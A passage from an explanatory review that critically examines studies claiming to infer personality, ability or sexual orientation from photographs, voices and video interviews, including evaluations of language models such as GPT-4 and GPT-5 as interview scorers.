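| The same people in a pose of their own | .42 | .20 | .12 | .18 | .35 |
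| Network, men | .19 | .21 | .36 | .21 | .19 |
| Network, women | .27 | .24 | .34 | .28 | .14 |

Strangers judge extraversion most accurately, except from selfies, and can tell very little about conscientiousness. The two rows for the same 123 people are the most informative. When these people could pose as they liked, judges' accuracy rose from .17 to .35 for openness and from −.11 to .20 for agreeableness. With so few people, chance may explain part of the rise, but their bone structure was the same in both pictures, so the rest must come from how they chose to present themselves.

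Much higher figures, up to .78 for extraversion, come from studies of composite faces. Researchers blend the photographs of many people who score high on a trait into one image and those of many low scorers into another, then ask judges to tell the two apart. Blending 100 faces shrinks the accidental differences between individuals about tenfold, so a tiny average difference between the groups becomes easy to see. An employer looking at one applicant's face sees those accidental differences at full size.

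### A network trained on questionnaires

Kachur and colleagues, some of whom worked for private companies, recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through advertisements on social networks and offered them a free personality report. The volunteers answered a 75-item questionnaire and uploaded photographs of themselves. The researchers asked for good lighting, a neutral expression and no make-up. After discarding careless answers, celebrity pictures and faces with strong expressions, they had 31,367 photographs of 12,447 people. They converted the pictures to greyscale and cropped them so that the eyes were always in the same place.

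The researchers then trained two networks. The first learned to convert a face into 128 numbers, using about 2 million photographs from the internet. These numbers differ between people but stay much the same across pictures of one person. The second learned to predict questionnaire scores from those numbers, separately for men and women. They tested the networks on 1,245 people whose data they had kept out of training.

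The correlations with self-report ranged from .14 to .36 and averaged .24. Luck can't explain these results, because all ten correlations were positive in people who were not in the network's training data. Luck is a problem in small studies, however. Critics at McGill University point out that software tested on 18 personality factors and two small sets of photographs will beat chance on a couple of the factors by luck. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive in 18 independent tests is 60%.

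These results are still too weak to be much use for judging an individual. Kachur and colleagues calculate that the network would correctly pick which of two random people scores higher on a trait 58% of the time. Its scores differed from the questionnaire results by an average of between 0.89 and 1.04 standard deviations. (About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.) If the questionnaire scores follow a bell curve, rating everyone as average without looking at the photographs would have given an error of only about 0.80. The network's error was larger because the researchers standardised its scores, which spread them as widely as the questionnaire scores. Such weak evidence justifies a much narrower spread. Moving the network's scores most of the way back towards the mean would reduce the error to about 0.77, only slightly better than rating everyone as average.

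The network's scores also fail a test of discriminant evidence, because the predicted traits do not correlate with one another as the self-reported traits do. Among women, questionnaire scores for conscientiousness and neuroticism correlated −.51, while the network's scores correlated −.77. People who rated themselves as more agreeable also tended to rate themselves as more open to experience, but the network tended to give lower openness scores to people it scored as more agreeable. Kachur and colleagues suggest that differences in picture quality may have strengthened the correlations between the predicted traits.

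Picture quality might also help explain why the network did best on conscientiousness, which human judges can hardly see. The volunteers were given instructions, and conscientious people are more likely to follow them. Age is another possible explanation. Each network covered everyone of one sex from 18 to 60, older adults tend to describe themselves as more conscientious, and age is visible in the face. If age correlated .25 with the questionnaire scores, a program that only estimated age could reach a correlation of nearly .25.

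Kachur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the shape of a face from the choices people make when they photograph themselves. A 2017 study that they cite removed many of those choices by scanning faces in three dimensions under controlled conditions. The correlations were between .11 and .21 for 405 men, and between −.06 and .11 for 429 women. Such weak correlations would be expected if much of the information in ordinary photographs came from how people present themselves, but the software also had less to learn from because the sample was smaller.

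### The Photo Big 5

The most widely discussed study of this kind, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026), used an updated version of the same network to score the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 people with MBAs from American business schools. It reports that these scores, which it calls the "Photo Big 5", predict the rank of a person's school, pay, job changes and promotion about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background does. It also finds that people tend to enter occupations that value their photo-based traits, and earn more when they do.

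The detailed figures here come from a March 2025 draft by Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues. It covers 70,593 men and 26,316 women who graduated between 2000 and 2023 and took a first job in the United States. For each outcome, the researchers fitted a regression, used its weights to combine each person's five personality scores into one index, and compared the top fifth of people on that index with the bottom fifth. A "desirable" personality in this study is therefore the mix of scores that best predicted the outcome in the same data.

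With all controls, men in the top fifth had attended schools ranked 2.6 places higher than men in the bottom fifth, and the difference for women was 6.6 places. Estimated pay in the first job after the MBA differed by 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women after adjusting only for graduation year, and by 4.3% and 4.7% with all controls. These pay gaps are small in a population where a man at the 75th percentile earned twice as much as one at the 25th. Without controls, the five scores accounted for 0.1% of the variance in school rank among men and 1.2% among women.

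Guenzel and colleagues note that the 4.3% gap between men in the top and bottom fifths of personality scores is larger than the 3.5% gap between Black and White graduates and the 1.4% gap associated with one standard deviation of attractiveness. The second comparison is misleading, because the averages of the top and bottom fifths of a bell curve are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. A difference of 2.8 standard deviations in attractiveness corresponds to a gap of about 3.9% for men, nearly the same as the gap for personality scores.

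Fitting the index to the outcome also guarantees a positive gap, even if the scores are meaningless. This effect is negligible with 70,000 men but large in small samples. For students at several top schools, the researchers found that controlling for grades and test scores did not reduce the link between the photo scores and pay. The gap among the 217 women was 16%. If pay varies by about half a log unit, roughly its spread in the full sample, five random scores would typically produce a gap of about 20% in a group that size. The result for the 883 men is better evidence, because their gap was 22% and chance would give about 10%.

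All the pay figures in the data are estimates by the data company Revelio Labs, whose model uses job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two people of similar experience with the same title at the same firm in the same city would get much the same estimate, whatever they really earned. The pay results therefore mostly reflect which jobs people hold, and can't show whether one person negotiates better or earns a larger bonus than a colleague.

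The sample has no measurements of personality either. The main objection in Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* is that none of the graduates took a Big Five test to confirm what the software had inferred. The defence, according to Knowledge at Wharton, is that the model had already been validated on other large datasets. But the photo scores have a correlation of about .24 with self-report, so roughly 94% of their variance is unrelated to how people describe themselves, and any part of that 94% could be what predicts pay.

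Among men, one standard deviation of photo-based extraversion goes with 1.7% higher pay, and in the 2020 study the photo score correlated .19 with self-reported extraversion. If photographs predict pay only through actual extraversion, then one standard deviation of that trait must go with roughly 9% higher pay (1.7 / .19). A questionnaire sent to the same graduates could check this.

The best evidence that the photo-based scores reflect personality is that they relate to outcomes in ways that resemble questionnaire results. Photo-based conscientiousness goes with higher-ranked schools and extraversion with lower-ranked ones, which fits survey research on academic performance. Both traits also go with higher pay for men before the researchers control for school, which fits surveys linking them to better job performance. The match is only partial, because photo-based agreeableness goes with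 better schools for men but worse ones for women, and photo-based conscientiousness goes with slower pay growth for women.

The correlations between the photo scores match those between the questionnaire scores less well. In the questionnaires of Kachur's male volunteers, conscientiousness correlated .41 with agreeableness and −.12 with openness. Among the male MBA graduates, the photo scores with the same names correlated −.30 and .64, respectively. The selection of people into MBA programs can distort correlations, but it would have to distort them a lot to reverse both signs.

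In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the writer was "impressed" by the paper. Guenzel and colleagues say they don't advocate using such scores in hiring, because that would mean judging people by features they can hardly change.

### Why a photograph might predict pay

Guenzel and colleagues propose three ways faces and personalities could become linked. Genes influence both, and the researchers cite estimates that genetic differences account for 30–60% of the variance in Big Five traits. Hormones such as testosterone may affect both facial growth and behaviour, before and after birth. The way others treat people may also shape their personalities, so that someone with a babyish face, whom others expect to be gentle, becomes more agreeable. Kachur and colleagues add that years of smiling or frowning may leave wrinkles.

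These are reasons to look for a link, but they don't establish one. Genes affect both height and musical ability, for example, without making tall people more musical. For genes to link two traits, the traits have to share some of the same genes, or the genes for each have to tend to be inherited together. Researchers have connected one simple facial measurement, the ratio of width to height, with aggression, risk-taking and ambition, but Kachur and colleagues describe findings on facial features and personality as inconsistent and hard to replicate.

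There are several rival explanations in which the photograph predicts pay without revealing personality.

| Rival explanation | Controls in the 2025 draft | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Photo quality | Blur, lighting adjustments, probability of retouching | Photograph everyone with the same camera and lighting |
| Grooming and self-presentation | Facial expression and glasses, but not hair, beard or make-up | Photograph the same people before and after they get ready for an interview |
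| Social class | School, and race as software infers it from name and face, but not parents' income | Compare brothers or sisters |
| Employers who respond to looks | Attractiveness as scored by software, but not how competent or trustworthy a face seems | Compare employers who see candidates with employers who don't |
| Jobs that change the photograph | None in the main sample | Use only photographs from before the job |

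After adjustment for graduation year and race, the pay gap for men was 10.9%. Controlling for attractiveness and image features as well cut it to 4.6%, so more than half of the gap overlapped with looks, expression and picture quality. Agreeableness had been the strongest predictor, worth 3.5% per standard deviation, but the same controls cut that to 1.2%, and adding age at graduation reduced it to almost nothing. These controls may overcorrect, since extraverts might smile in photographs because they are extraverts. But the gap might also shrink further with controls for things nobody measured.

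The controls don't address when the photographs were taken. The men were 30 on average when they finished their MBAs, but looked 34 in their photographs. Many of the photographs that supposedly predict pay in the men's first jobs must therefore have been taken after those jobs began. A new banker may buy better suits, get a better haircut and pay for a professional portrait.

Employers' reactions to faces are a serious rival explanation because independent evidence shows that looks are linked to pay and hiring. In *A Corporate Beauty Contest*, Graham, Harvey and Puri had almost 2,000 people judge photographs of chief executives, and found that executives who looked more competent were paid more. According to *Do Looks Matter for an Academic Career in Economics*, better-looking economists get jobs at higher-ranked institutions after their PhDs, but their work is also cited more. The extra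 citations could mean that attractive economists do better research, or that readers favour them too.

Comparing several photographs of the same person can help rule out some of these rival explanations. For 273 graduates, Guenzel and colleagues had both a LinkedIn photograph and one from a student directory, taken about eight years earlier. Graduates whose directory scores differed by one point had LinkedIn scores that differed by 0.57 to 0.69 points on average, depending on the trait. In Kachur's test data, differences between people, rather than between pictures of the same person, accounted for 79% to 88% of the variance in scores. These results make it unlikely that lighting or a momentary expression produces most of the score.

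But the scores are stable partly because Kachur's team trained the first network to give similar numbers for different pictures of one face. A program designed to recognise people will rate the same person consistently even if the ratings have nothing to do with personality. Attractiveness, class and a habitual hairstyle can also last for eight years. In a stronger test, researchers would give the graduates a personality questionnaire, ask their colleagues to rate their personalities too, and photograph everyone in the same conditions before they apply for jobs. If the photo score still predicted their real pay after accounting for those measures of personality, something else in the photograph would account for much of the prediction.

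### The case of sexual orientation

The dispute about presentation is sharpest over a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who trained a classifier on photographs from a dating site. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier identified which was which 81% of the time. It did so 71% of the time for women. Wang and Kosinski thought the results fitted a theory that prenatal hormones affect both sexual orientation and the face.

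*Physiognomy's New Clothes*, by Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov, had already criticised attempts to identify criminals from their faces. The three replied to Wang and Kosinski that gay and straight people differ on average in make-up, glasses, facial hair and the angle from which they take selfies. People on a dating site also have good reason to signal whom they hope to meet. A classifier that relies on these cues could be accurate on dating profiles and much less accurate on passport photographs.

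An experiment by Datta and colleagues shows that a classifier can be accurate using presentation alone. They asked two image models, from Google and OpenAI, to make each of 1,002 computer-generated faces "look gay" or "look straight", which the models often did. New classifiers could then distinguish the "gay" images from the "straight" ones with 83–88% accuracy, but did no better than chance when both sets had the same label. The people in the pictures have no sexual orientation, so the classifiers detected only how the image models depict gay and straight people. Wang and Kosinski's labels came from real people, so their classifier may have detected something beyond presentation, but its accuracy can't show that it did.

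### Voices

There is less evidence on voices, and it concerns simpler measurements. The largest study, by Julia Stern and colleagues in 2021, combined eleven datasets of voice recordings and questionnaires from 2,217 people. Within each sex, people with lower-pitched voices tended to describe themselves as more extraverted and dominant. Men and women have to be analyzed separately because men's voices are so much lower that a mixed sample would mainly show differences between the sexes.

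Voice pitch depends partly on anatomy and partly on behaviour, so a link between pitch and personality has the same competing explanations as a link between faces and personality. Listeners tend to hear low voices as dominant, and a speaker who wants to seem in charge can lower their voice. Others may also defer to someone with a deep voice until that person becomes more assertive, much as they might treat someone with a babyish face as gentle.

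Interviews add a further difficulty because nerves raise the pitch of a voice. A program that relied on Stern's finding would rate a nervous candidate as less extraverted than she is, while Hickman's models might rate her as more extraverted.

Software can also learn to estimate personality from what people say. Guenzel and colleagues cite research by Ian Gow and others, who trained a model on conference calls and personality surveys of managers and found that its scores predicted companies' policies. The model used the language of the calls, so this finding is evidence about words rather than tone of voice.

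### The impression and the person

Computer scientists call the impression that someone makes on others "apparent personality". A model trained on interviewers' ratings learns to predict this impression. If everyone thinks square jaws look determined, the model will learn to give square-jawed people high scores for determination, and its scores will closely match those of new raters even if square-jawed people give up as easily as anyone else.

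Newer systems that combine vision and language usually distinguish this impression from the person's own traits, at least in name. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing You at First Glance*, built one to help a robot form a first impression of a stranger from the face alone. It predicts a person's type in the popular Myers–Briggs scheme, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or preferences. They took images from several large face datasets, including collections of celebrity photographs, and the types from the Personality Database, a website where users vote on the personalities of well-known people. They trained the model on 3,092 people and tested it on 216 others.

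Fans who vote on an actor's type have usually watched films and interviews, so their votes may reflect a public image more than a first impression. The votes are also not self-reports. Labels with a majority of 75% or less had no weight in training, so the model learned from the people voters agreed about most.

It named the most popular type for 26% of the people in the test when it used all their photographs, and for 19% of individual photographs. Guessing at random among the 16 types would be right about 6% of the time, but some types are more common than others, so always guessing the most common one would do better. It was right for 63% of people about whether they were introverted or extraverted, the trait strangers judge best from ordinary photographs.

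An impression can also affect a career whether or not it is accurate. If employers prefer candidates who look conscientious, a model of apparent conscientiousness will predict who gets hired and how much they earn, even if people who look conscientious are no more likely than others to finish work on time.

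## Tests of whether interview scores agree with other measures of the same trait

If a model has learned interviewers' impressions, its scores will tend to match new interviewers' ratings, even if the impressions are wrong. Psychologists therefore also check whether a score agrees with measures of the same trait taken a different way, and whether it agrees with those more closely than with measures of other traits. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined these two checks in the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods.

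The smallest possible matrix has two traits and two methods. This one comes from the much larger tables of Hickman and colleagues, who scored 432 students using models built on interviews with online workers. The interviewer ratings come from people who watched the students' videos.

| | Machine: extraversion | Machine: conscientiousness | Interviewers: extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: conscientiousness | .21 | | |
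| Interviewers: extraversion | .64 | .17 | |
| Interviewers: conscientiousness | .28 | .32 | .29 |

The .64 and the .32 are correlations between two measures of the same trait, so they should be high. The .28 and the .17 are correlations between different traits measured in different ways, and should be the lowest in the table. The .21 and the .29 are correlations between different traits measured in the same way. The method itself can raise these, for example if an interviewer's overall impression of a person affects the ratings of both traits, or if a model gives talkative people high scores on both.

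The machine's extraversion score passes this test easily. Its conscientiousness score barely passes, because the extraversion score predicted the interviewers' conscientiousness ratings almost as well (.28) as the conscientiousness score did (.32).

With five traits and two methods there are 45 correlations, so researchers usually summarise them with averages. Convergence is the average correlation between measures of the same trait by different methods. Two indices of discrimination then subtract the averages that ought to be lower:

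first index = convergence − average for different traits, different methods

second index = convergence − average for different traits, same method

Both should be positive. The second is harder to pass, because a shared method pushes up the number being subtracted.

### Three groups of mock interviews

Hickman and colleagues collected 1,073 usable interview recordings in three samples. In Sample 1, 324 online workers spent about three minutes telling a personal story or describing a dream job and a setback. In Sample 2, 432 undergraduates spent about seven minutes introducing themselves and describing times when they had led others or worked well in a team. In Sample 3, 317 undergraduates answered five questions, each written to draw out one of the Big Five traits. Nobody was applying for a job, though many students prepared carefully or re-recorded their answers.

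The researchers fitted 30 elastic net models, one for each combination of trait, sample and type of label (self-report or interviewer rating). They first tested each model on held-out people from the same sample, using the nested splitting described earlier. They then tested it on the other two samples, which had different questions and raters.

In Sample 1, scores from models trained on interviewer ratings had a convergence of .41 with those ratings. Correlations between different traits across methods averaged .18, so the first index is .41 − .18 = .23. Correlations between different traits within a method averaged .25, so the second is .41 − .25 = .16. The difference between .25 and .18 roughly measures how much sharing a method inflates a correlation.

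The table gives the same three averages for each model. The last two rows are from earlier studies that Hickman and colleagues used for comparison.

| | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, different methods | Different traits, same method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer ratings, Sample 1 | .41 | .18 | .25 |
| Interviewer ratings, Sample 2 | .42 | .19 | .32 |
| Interviewer ratings, Sample 3 | .38 | .23 | .36 |
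| Self-reports, Sample 1 | .06 | .06 | .21 |
| Self-reports, Sample 2 | .11 | .09 | .13 |
| Self-reports, Sample 3 | .19 | .08 | .16 |
| Structured personality interviews (2005) | .32 | .20 | .43 |
| Models of Facebook posts (2015) | .38 | .11 | .23 |

The models trained on interviewer ratings had a much higher average convergence than those trained on self-reports (.40 against .12). They also separated the traits better than the 2005 interviews did, although those interviews were designed to measure narrower facets of personality, which are harder to tell apart.

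The models for Sample 3 separated the traits worst, even though its questions were designed to separate them. This is probably because the raters' average ratings had a reliability of only .49 for openness and .51 for emotional stability, and a model can't learn a distinction that is inconsistent in its labels.

In new samples, the convergence of the models trained on interviewer ratings fell only slightly, to .37. Performance in new samples matters because some vendors train a model on one set of questions and then let employers write their own questions. The conscientiousness model from Sample 2 did better on the other samples (.52) than on its own (.41), but the agreeableness model from the same sample dropped from .44 to .28.

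Some models clearly failed, which the averages don't show. When Hickman and colleagues applied the openness model from Sample 3 to the other two samples, its scores correlated .42 and .46 with interviewers' ratings of extraversion, but only .23 and .30 with their ratings of openness. An employer who bought this score as a measure of openness would instead get a fair measure of how extraverted people seemed.

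### Agreement with raters and agreement with self-reports

The two methods in this study are closely related, because the models learned from interviewers' ratings. A convergence of .40 therefore mainly shows how well the models reproduce interviewers' impressions.

Hickman and colleagues counted a model as successful if it agreed with the average rating as closely as one rater agrees with another. This is a lenient standard, because an average of several raters is easier to agree with than a single rater. In Sample 1, two raters' scores correlated at .46 on average, which implies that one rater would correlate at about .58 with the average of three others. The models correlated with the average rating at .41. Extraversion was the exception, with a correlation of .65 for the model and an estimated .62 for a single rater.

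The study did not run the better test of correlating self-reports directly with the scores of models trained on interviewer ratings. Interviewer ratings correlated only weakly with self-reports (.09 for conscientiousness, .33 for extraversion). If the machine scores relate to self-reports only through the interviewers' impressions, the expected correlations in a new sample are about .44 × .09 = .04 for conscientiousness and .64 × .33 = .21 for extraversion. The true correlations could be higher if the models pick up something that the interviewers missed.

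Models trained directly on self-reports did no better. In new samples, their scores correlated with self-reports at less than .10 on average. Small training samples may partly explain this, since these models were trained on 170 to 382 people, while the Facebook models had self-reports from nearly 70,000 and reached a correlation of .38. But models trained on interviewer ratings did far better with similarly small samples, as Hickman and colleagues had expected.

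Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that raters and models may share the same mistakes. They note that consistency across samples may reflect stereotypes based on appearance and common habits of interpreting behaviour. But they add that some apparent halo could be accurate, because socially desirable qualities may really go together. Their data can't settle this without a measure of the traits from outside the interview.

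Students' own reports of their grades and test scores were the closest they came to such a measure. Self-reported conscientiousness correlated .22 and .25 with high-school grades in the two student samples, in line with earlier research. Machine-scored conscientiousness correlated .09 to .21 with those grades, but machine-scored extraversion did at least as well in all four comparisons (.12 to .22), although research gives little reason to expect extraverts to get better grades. Neither machine score was reliably related to college grades. The results for agreeableness were more consistent with validity. Machine-scored agreeableness correlated negatively with mathematics test scores (−.12 to −.25), as did self-reported agreeableness (−.24 and −.21).

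### The same person two weeks later

The next table shows the results by trait for the 99 students who answered the same questions twice, along with the correlations in new samples. The first three columns of numbers are for models trained on interviewer ratings.

| | Agreement with raters, new samples | Same model, both occasions | Different models, both occasions | Self-report models: agreement with self-reports, new samples |
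|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .64 | .70 | .66 | .07 |
| Agreeableness | .26 | .43 | .19 | .09 |
| Conscientiousness | .44 | .65 | .53 | .04 |
| Emotional stability | .21 | .23 | .05 | .10 |
| Openness | .29 | .52 | .31 | .07 |

The average correlation between scores from the same model on both occasions is about .50. If the scores follow a bell curve, a third of the candidates who scored in the top half the first time would fall into the bottom half the second time. The share would be a quarter for extraversion and 43% for emotional stability, which is close to the 50% that random scores would give.

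Part of the inconsistency comes from what people choose to talk about. Someone who describes a group project one week may describe a summer job the next, and use different words. An earlier version of the system, which counted only broad categories of words instead of individual words and phrases, produced somewhat more stable scores, with averages of .56 to .63 for the models trained on interviewer ratings.

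Extraversion and emotional stability are at opposite ends of the table. Talking a lot, loudly and with a smile is close to what people mean by extraversion, so that trait is largely visible in a recording, while worry mostly isn't. The raters agreed much less about emotional stability, and two models trained in the same way on different samples of their ratings gave the same students almost unrelated scores for it (.05).

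The self-report model for agreeableness from Sample 2 was reliable but not valid. Its scores had a retest correlation of .85, higher than many personality questionnaires achieve over long periods, but in new samples they correlated only .10 with self-reported agreeableness.

### Words, voice and face

Hickman and colleagues added up the weights for words, voice and face in the models trained on interviewer ratings. Words had 80–87% of the weight for agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. For conscientiousness, words had 54%, the voice 36% and the face 9%. Only for extraversion did the voice have more weight (38%) than words (34%), with 28% for the face. The extraversion weights varied widely between samples, with words at 17.5% in the model from Sample 1 and 60% in the one from Sample 3, though both predicted raters' judgements equally well.

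These shares describe how a model reaches its score, but they don't show how much accuracy it would lose without one of the channels. The channels overlap. A cheerful person may say friendly things in a lively voice while smiling, so a model without data on the smile can often make up for it with the words.

The words mostly look sensible. Phrases containing "help" raised agreeableness scores in all three samples, and "creative" was among the most heavily weighted words for openness in two. But candidates could easily use such words on purpose. Hickman and colleagues point out that nobody knew whether candidates could fake these scores, although a main argument for using automated interviews instead of questionnaires is that candidates can fake questionnaires.

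HireVue announced in 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. It said advances in language processing had made words much more predictive, so "visual analysis no longer significantly added value". The company also had a reputation to protect. A year earlier, EPIC had complained that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. EPIC reports that the company acknowledged the public outcry and said the technology "wasn't worth the concern".

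Neither of HireVue's reasons was an admission that facial analysis measured the wrong thing. "No longer" implies that the company thought faces had once added something useful. "Value" here means better prediction of whatever labels HireVue used, which could improve or fail to improve regardless of whether the scores measured the traits they named. The decision is good evidence that a commercial developer with millions of interviews found facial data nearly redundant once it had the words, but not that scores based on words are valid.

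*Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2019) tested IBM's Watson Personality Insights, a commercial program that estimated personality from text. The study compared the program's scores for video interviews with self-ratings and observers' ratings. It found some weak agreement for openness and agreeableness, none for extraversion or conscientiousness, and correlations in the wrong direction for neuroticism. The program's developers had built it on Twitter posts, which differ from the way people talk in interviews.

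A simple word count made for interviews can do better. In *Examining personality assessment in asynchronous video interviews (AVI)*, a University of Cape Town thesis, Cronje (2025) wrote a fixed list of keywords for each trait and counted them in 161 mock interviews. The counts correlated .29 overall with the judgements of 15 trained raters. That isn't far below the .37 for Hickman's models in new samples, although the two figures come from different traits and questions.

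### Real applicants

People in mock interviews have less reason to try to impress than people who need a job. Stevenor, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Validity evidence for personality scores from algorithms trained on low-stakes verbal data*, trained models on interviewers' ratings of low-stakes interviews and used them to score 107 real applicants. The models counted words and also used the language model RoBERTa to turn the answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning.

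The researchers compared the machine scores with three other measures of each applicant's personality: interviewers' ratings, the applicant's own ratings, and ratings by references, who know the applicant from outside the interview. The references' ratings are the most useful for judging validity. The machine scores were closest to the interviewers' ratings. Both were also related in much the same way to applicants' behaviour in the interview, their background and how hireable they seemed. The models therefore still reflected how interviewers see applicants when they were moved from practice interviews to real ones.

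All four kinds of measure, including the questionnaires, separated the traits poorly, so the problem is less likely to lie with the machine alone. Applicants who want a job may describe themselves as good at everything, and references who want to help may describe them the same way.

Stevenor and colleagues also found that machine scores for every trait except emotional stability correlated strongly with the number of words an applicant spoke. In Hickman's earlier models, a higher word count raised both extraversion and conscientiousness scores in all three samples. A long answer may be reasonable evidence of extraversion, and perhaps of careful preparation. But if length raises the scores for four traits, it also makes those scores correlate with one another. For example, two scores that each correlate .60 with word count, and have nothing else in common, will correlate .36 with each other.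 LASSO, a method that dropped more features from the model than elastic net did, separated the traits somewhat better, but still weakly.

In a second study, Stevenor and colleagues compared 25 people's scores with supervisors' later ratings of their work. The correlations were weak to moderate and not statistically significant. With so few people, a correlation would have to reach about .40 to be significant, so the study provides little evidence for or against a relationship.

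### Cognitive ability

Mental ability is in some ways a better subject for this kind of research than personality, because tests of it have right and wrong answers, so the labels need not depend on anyone's opinion. In *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) used two samples of mock interviews to train models on measures of general mental ability and verbal ability, and on strangers' ratings of people's "intellect".

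Words predicted cognitive ability best, and adding voice or face did not improve the prediction. The researchers therefore recommend using only words to assess it. This is stronger evidence than the share of weight each channel received in the personality study, because it shows what each channel adds to the prediction. It also removes the justification for lowering a candidate's "problem solving" score because of her expression or tone of voice.

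The models trained on strangers' ratings of intellect produced scores that were more strongly related to other measures of ability, and to outcomes, than the ratings themselves were. This can happen because each rater adds some personal quirks to a judgement. A model fitted to hundreds of people can keep what the judgements have in common, such as a response to vocabulary, and lose much of the rest. Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the same effect with the thermometer. But a model can improve on its raters in this way only if what they have in common is mostly right, because it will also keep any prejudice they share.

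Discriminant evidence was again limited. The models for general ability, verbal ability and intellect picked up similar behaviour, partly because these abilities overlap. It is still unclear whether the scores reflect reasoning or mainly a good vocabulary and fluent speech. HireVue's competency scores had a similar problem. In *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* (Liff and colleagues, 2024), average convergence was a high .66, but the average correlation between different competencies was .58.

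*Better job application systems* (2025) proposes building such tools around validated labels and behaviour that is hard to fake, and describes a prototype that assesses general mental ability from recorded interviews. These two principles may conflict if words are the best evidence of ability, because candidates can now have a language model write their answers.

### General language models as scorers

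*Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* (Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues, 2024) tested two general language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by checking their scores for 685 people's simulated interviews against human annotators' ratings. Without seeing any rated examples, the language models predicted personality about as well as a model built for the task, and sometimes better. But they did much better on some traits than on others, their test–retest reliability was too low, and they showed some biases. The researchers advised caution in using them for hiring.

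Two years later, several of the same researchers released a dataset that allows a more detailed test, described in *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026). The 646 participants, all American adults, applied for a fictitious management traineeship. They answered two general questions and four designed to draw out honesty-humility, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. They also filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. At least three raters, each with nine hours of training, scored every person.

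Better questions and training seem to have helped. The raters' judgements of conscientiousness correlated .41 with self-reports, compared with .09 in Hickman's samples. However, the question for conscientiousness asked people to think of times when their work or workspace was disorganised, and then asked, "How typical is that of you?" Someone who answers honestly is giving a self-report aloud, so raters who hear the answer are likely to agree with the questionnaire. An applicant who wanted the job might answer differently.

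Professional recruiters also rated the same people on integrity, collegiality, social versatility, willingness to develop and overall performance. All five ratings reflected a single underlying dimension, and the four competencies accounted for 87% of the variance in the overall rating. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the competencies are meaningful. It could equally be a halo effect, in which a recruiter's general impression of a person influences every rating, and a model trained on these ratings would reproduce it.

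Zhang and colleagues compared 27 scoring methods on 130 people, using the trained raters' judgements, not the self-reports, as the label. They measured accuracy by mean squared error (the average squared difference between the machine's score and the raters' average on a five-point scale), so lower values mean greater accuracy.

| Scorer | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Best method combining channels | .123 |
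| Best method using words only | .125 |
| Best method using video images only | .161 |
| Best method using the voice only | .190 |
| GPT-4, without examples or training | .638 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without examples or training | .769 |

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the error from giving everyone the average score. Zhang and colleagues don't report that error, but it may be about .214, averaged across the four traits. Two quite different image models had that average error and matched each other on every trait, as they would if both simply predicted the average score for everyone. If so, the best method using words accounts for roughly 40% of the variance in raters' judgements, the best using images for about 25%, and the best using the voice for about 11%. Choosing the best of many methods on the same 130 people inflates all three figures somewhat. Adding sound and images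 to words barely improved the result.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 had about three times the error that would have come from predicting the average score for every candidate. This may be compatible with the 2024 study, because mean squared error rises when a scorer uses the scale differently from the raters, even if both rank the candidates the same way. For example, if GPT-4 ranked the candidates exactly as the raters did but scored each one 0.7 points higher, its error would be .49, though its ranking would be perfect for an employer who wanted only the order. A large error does show that an employer shouldn't read a language model's "4 out of 5" as the score a trained rater would give.

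A newer model, GPT-5, had the same difficulty. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, tested it on 644 people from the same dataset, again using human raters' judgements as the label. Its error was .646, almost the same as GPT-4's in the earlier test. Its error was far lower on extraversion (.30) than on the other three traits (.70 to .81). On a second interview dataset, also labelled by human raters, its error was only .25, so performance depends heavily on the questions and the raters. These tests don't cover the stronger language models released since.

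Shan and colleagues then gave language models examples to learn from. For each candidate, their system finds five people from the other dataset who behaved in relevant ways, and shows a language model what they did and how human raters scored them. Three small open models score the candidate separately, and the system averages their scores. With the examples, the error fell from .405 to .228 on the first dataset and from .199 to .165 on the second.

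This is a large improvement, but an error of .228 is about the same as giving everyone the average rating would produce, if ratings vary as much across all 644 people as they seem to among Zhang's 130. The system's task was harder, though, because it had no ratings from the dataset it was scoring and so couldn't use their average. Much of the gain may come from learning how generously human raters use the scale. Shan and colleagues did show that the models did more than copy the five examples, since averaging the examples' ratings gave a larger error of .291. They describe the examples as evidence of how human raters interpret behaviour, so improving the system means reproducing those raters' judgments more closely.

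The choice of language model also affected the scores. On the first dataset, the three models' scores correlated with one another at between .53 and .74. Two employers using the same prompt with different models could therefore rank the same candidates quite differently.

*E-AVI* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026) reports the most unfavourable result for general models. The study used RecruitView, a public collection of 2,011 answers with ratings on 12 qualities, and a private set of interviews with 101 hotel employees, which human resources staff had rated. On RecruitView, GPT-4o's scores without examples had a rank correlation of −.42 with the ratings, so it tended to put people in the reverse order. On the hotel interviews the correlation was +.33. A scorer with no ability would average about zero, so a strongly negative result suggests a systematic cause, perhaps that the prompt and the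 dataset define the scales differently. The paper doesn't explain it. An employer could detect such a reversal only by comparing the scores with an outside measure.

Wang and colleagues' own system, trained on ratings, reached .54 on RecruitView and .64 on the hotel interviews, though the hotel test included only about ten people. Removing the words reduced the RecruitView figure to .44, removing the sound reduced it to .46, and removing the video reduced it to .49. Voice and face therefore contributed more here than in the other studies, at least to predicting ratings from people who had presumably been influenced by voice and face themselves.

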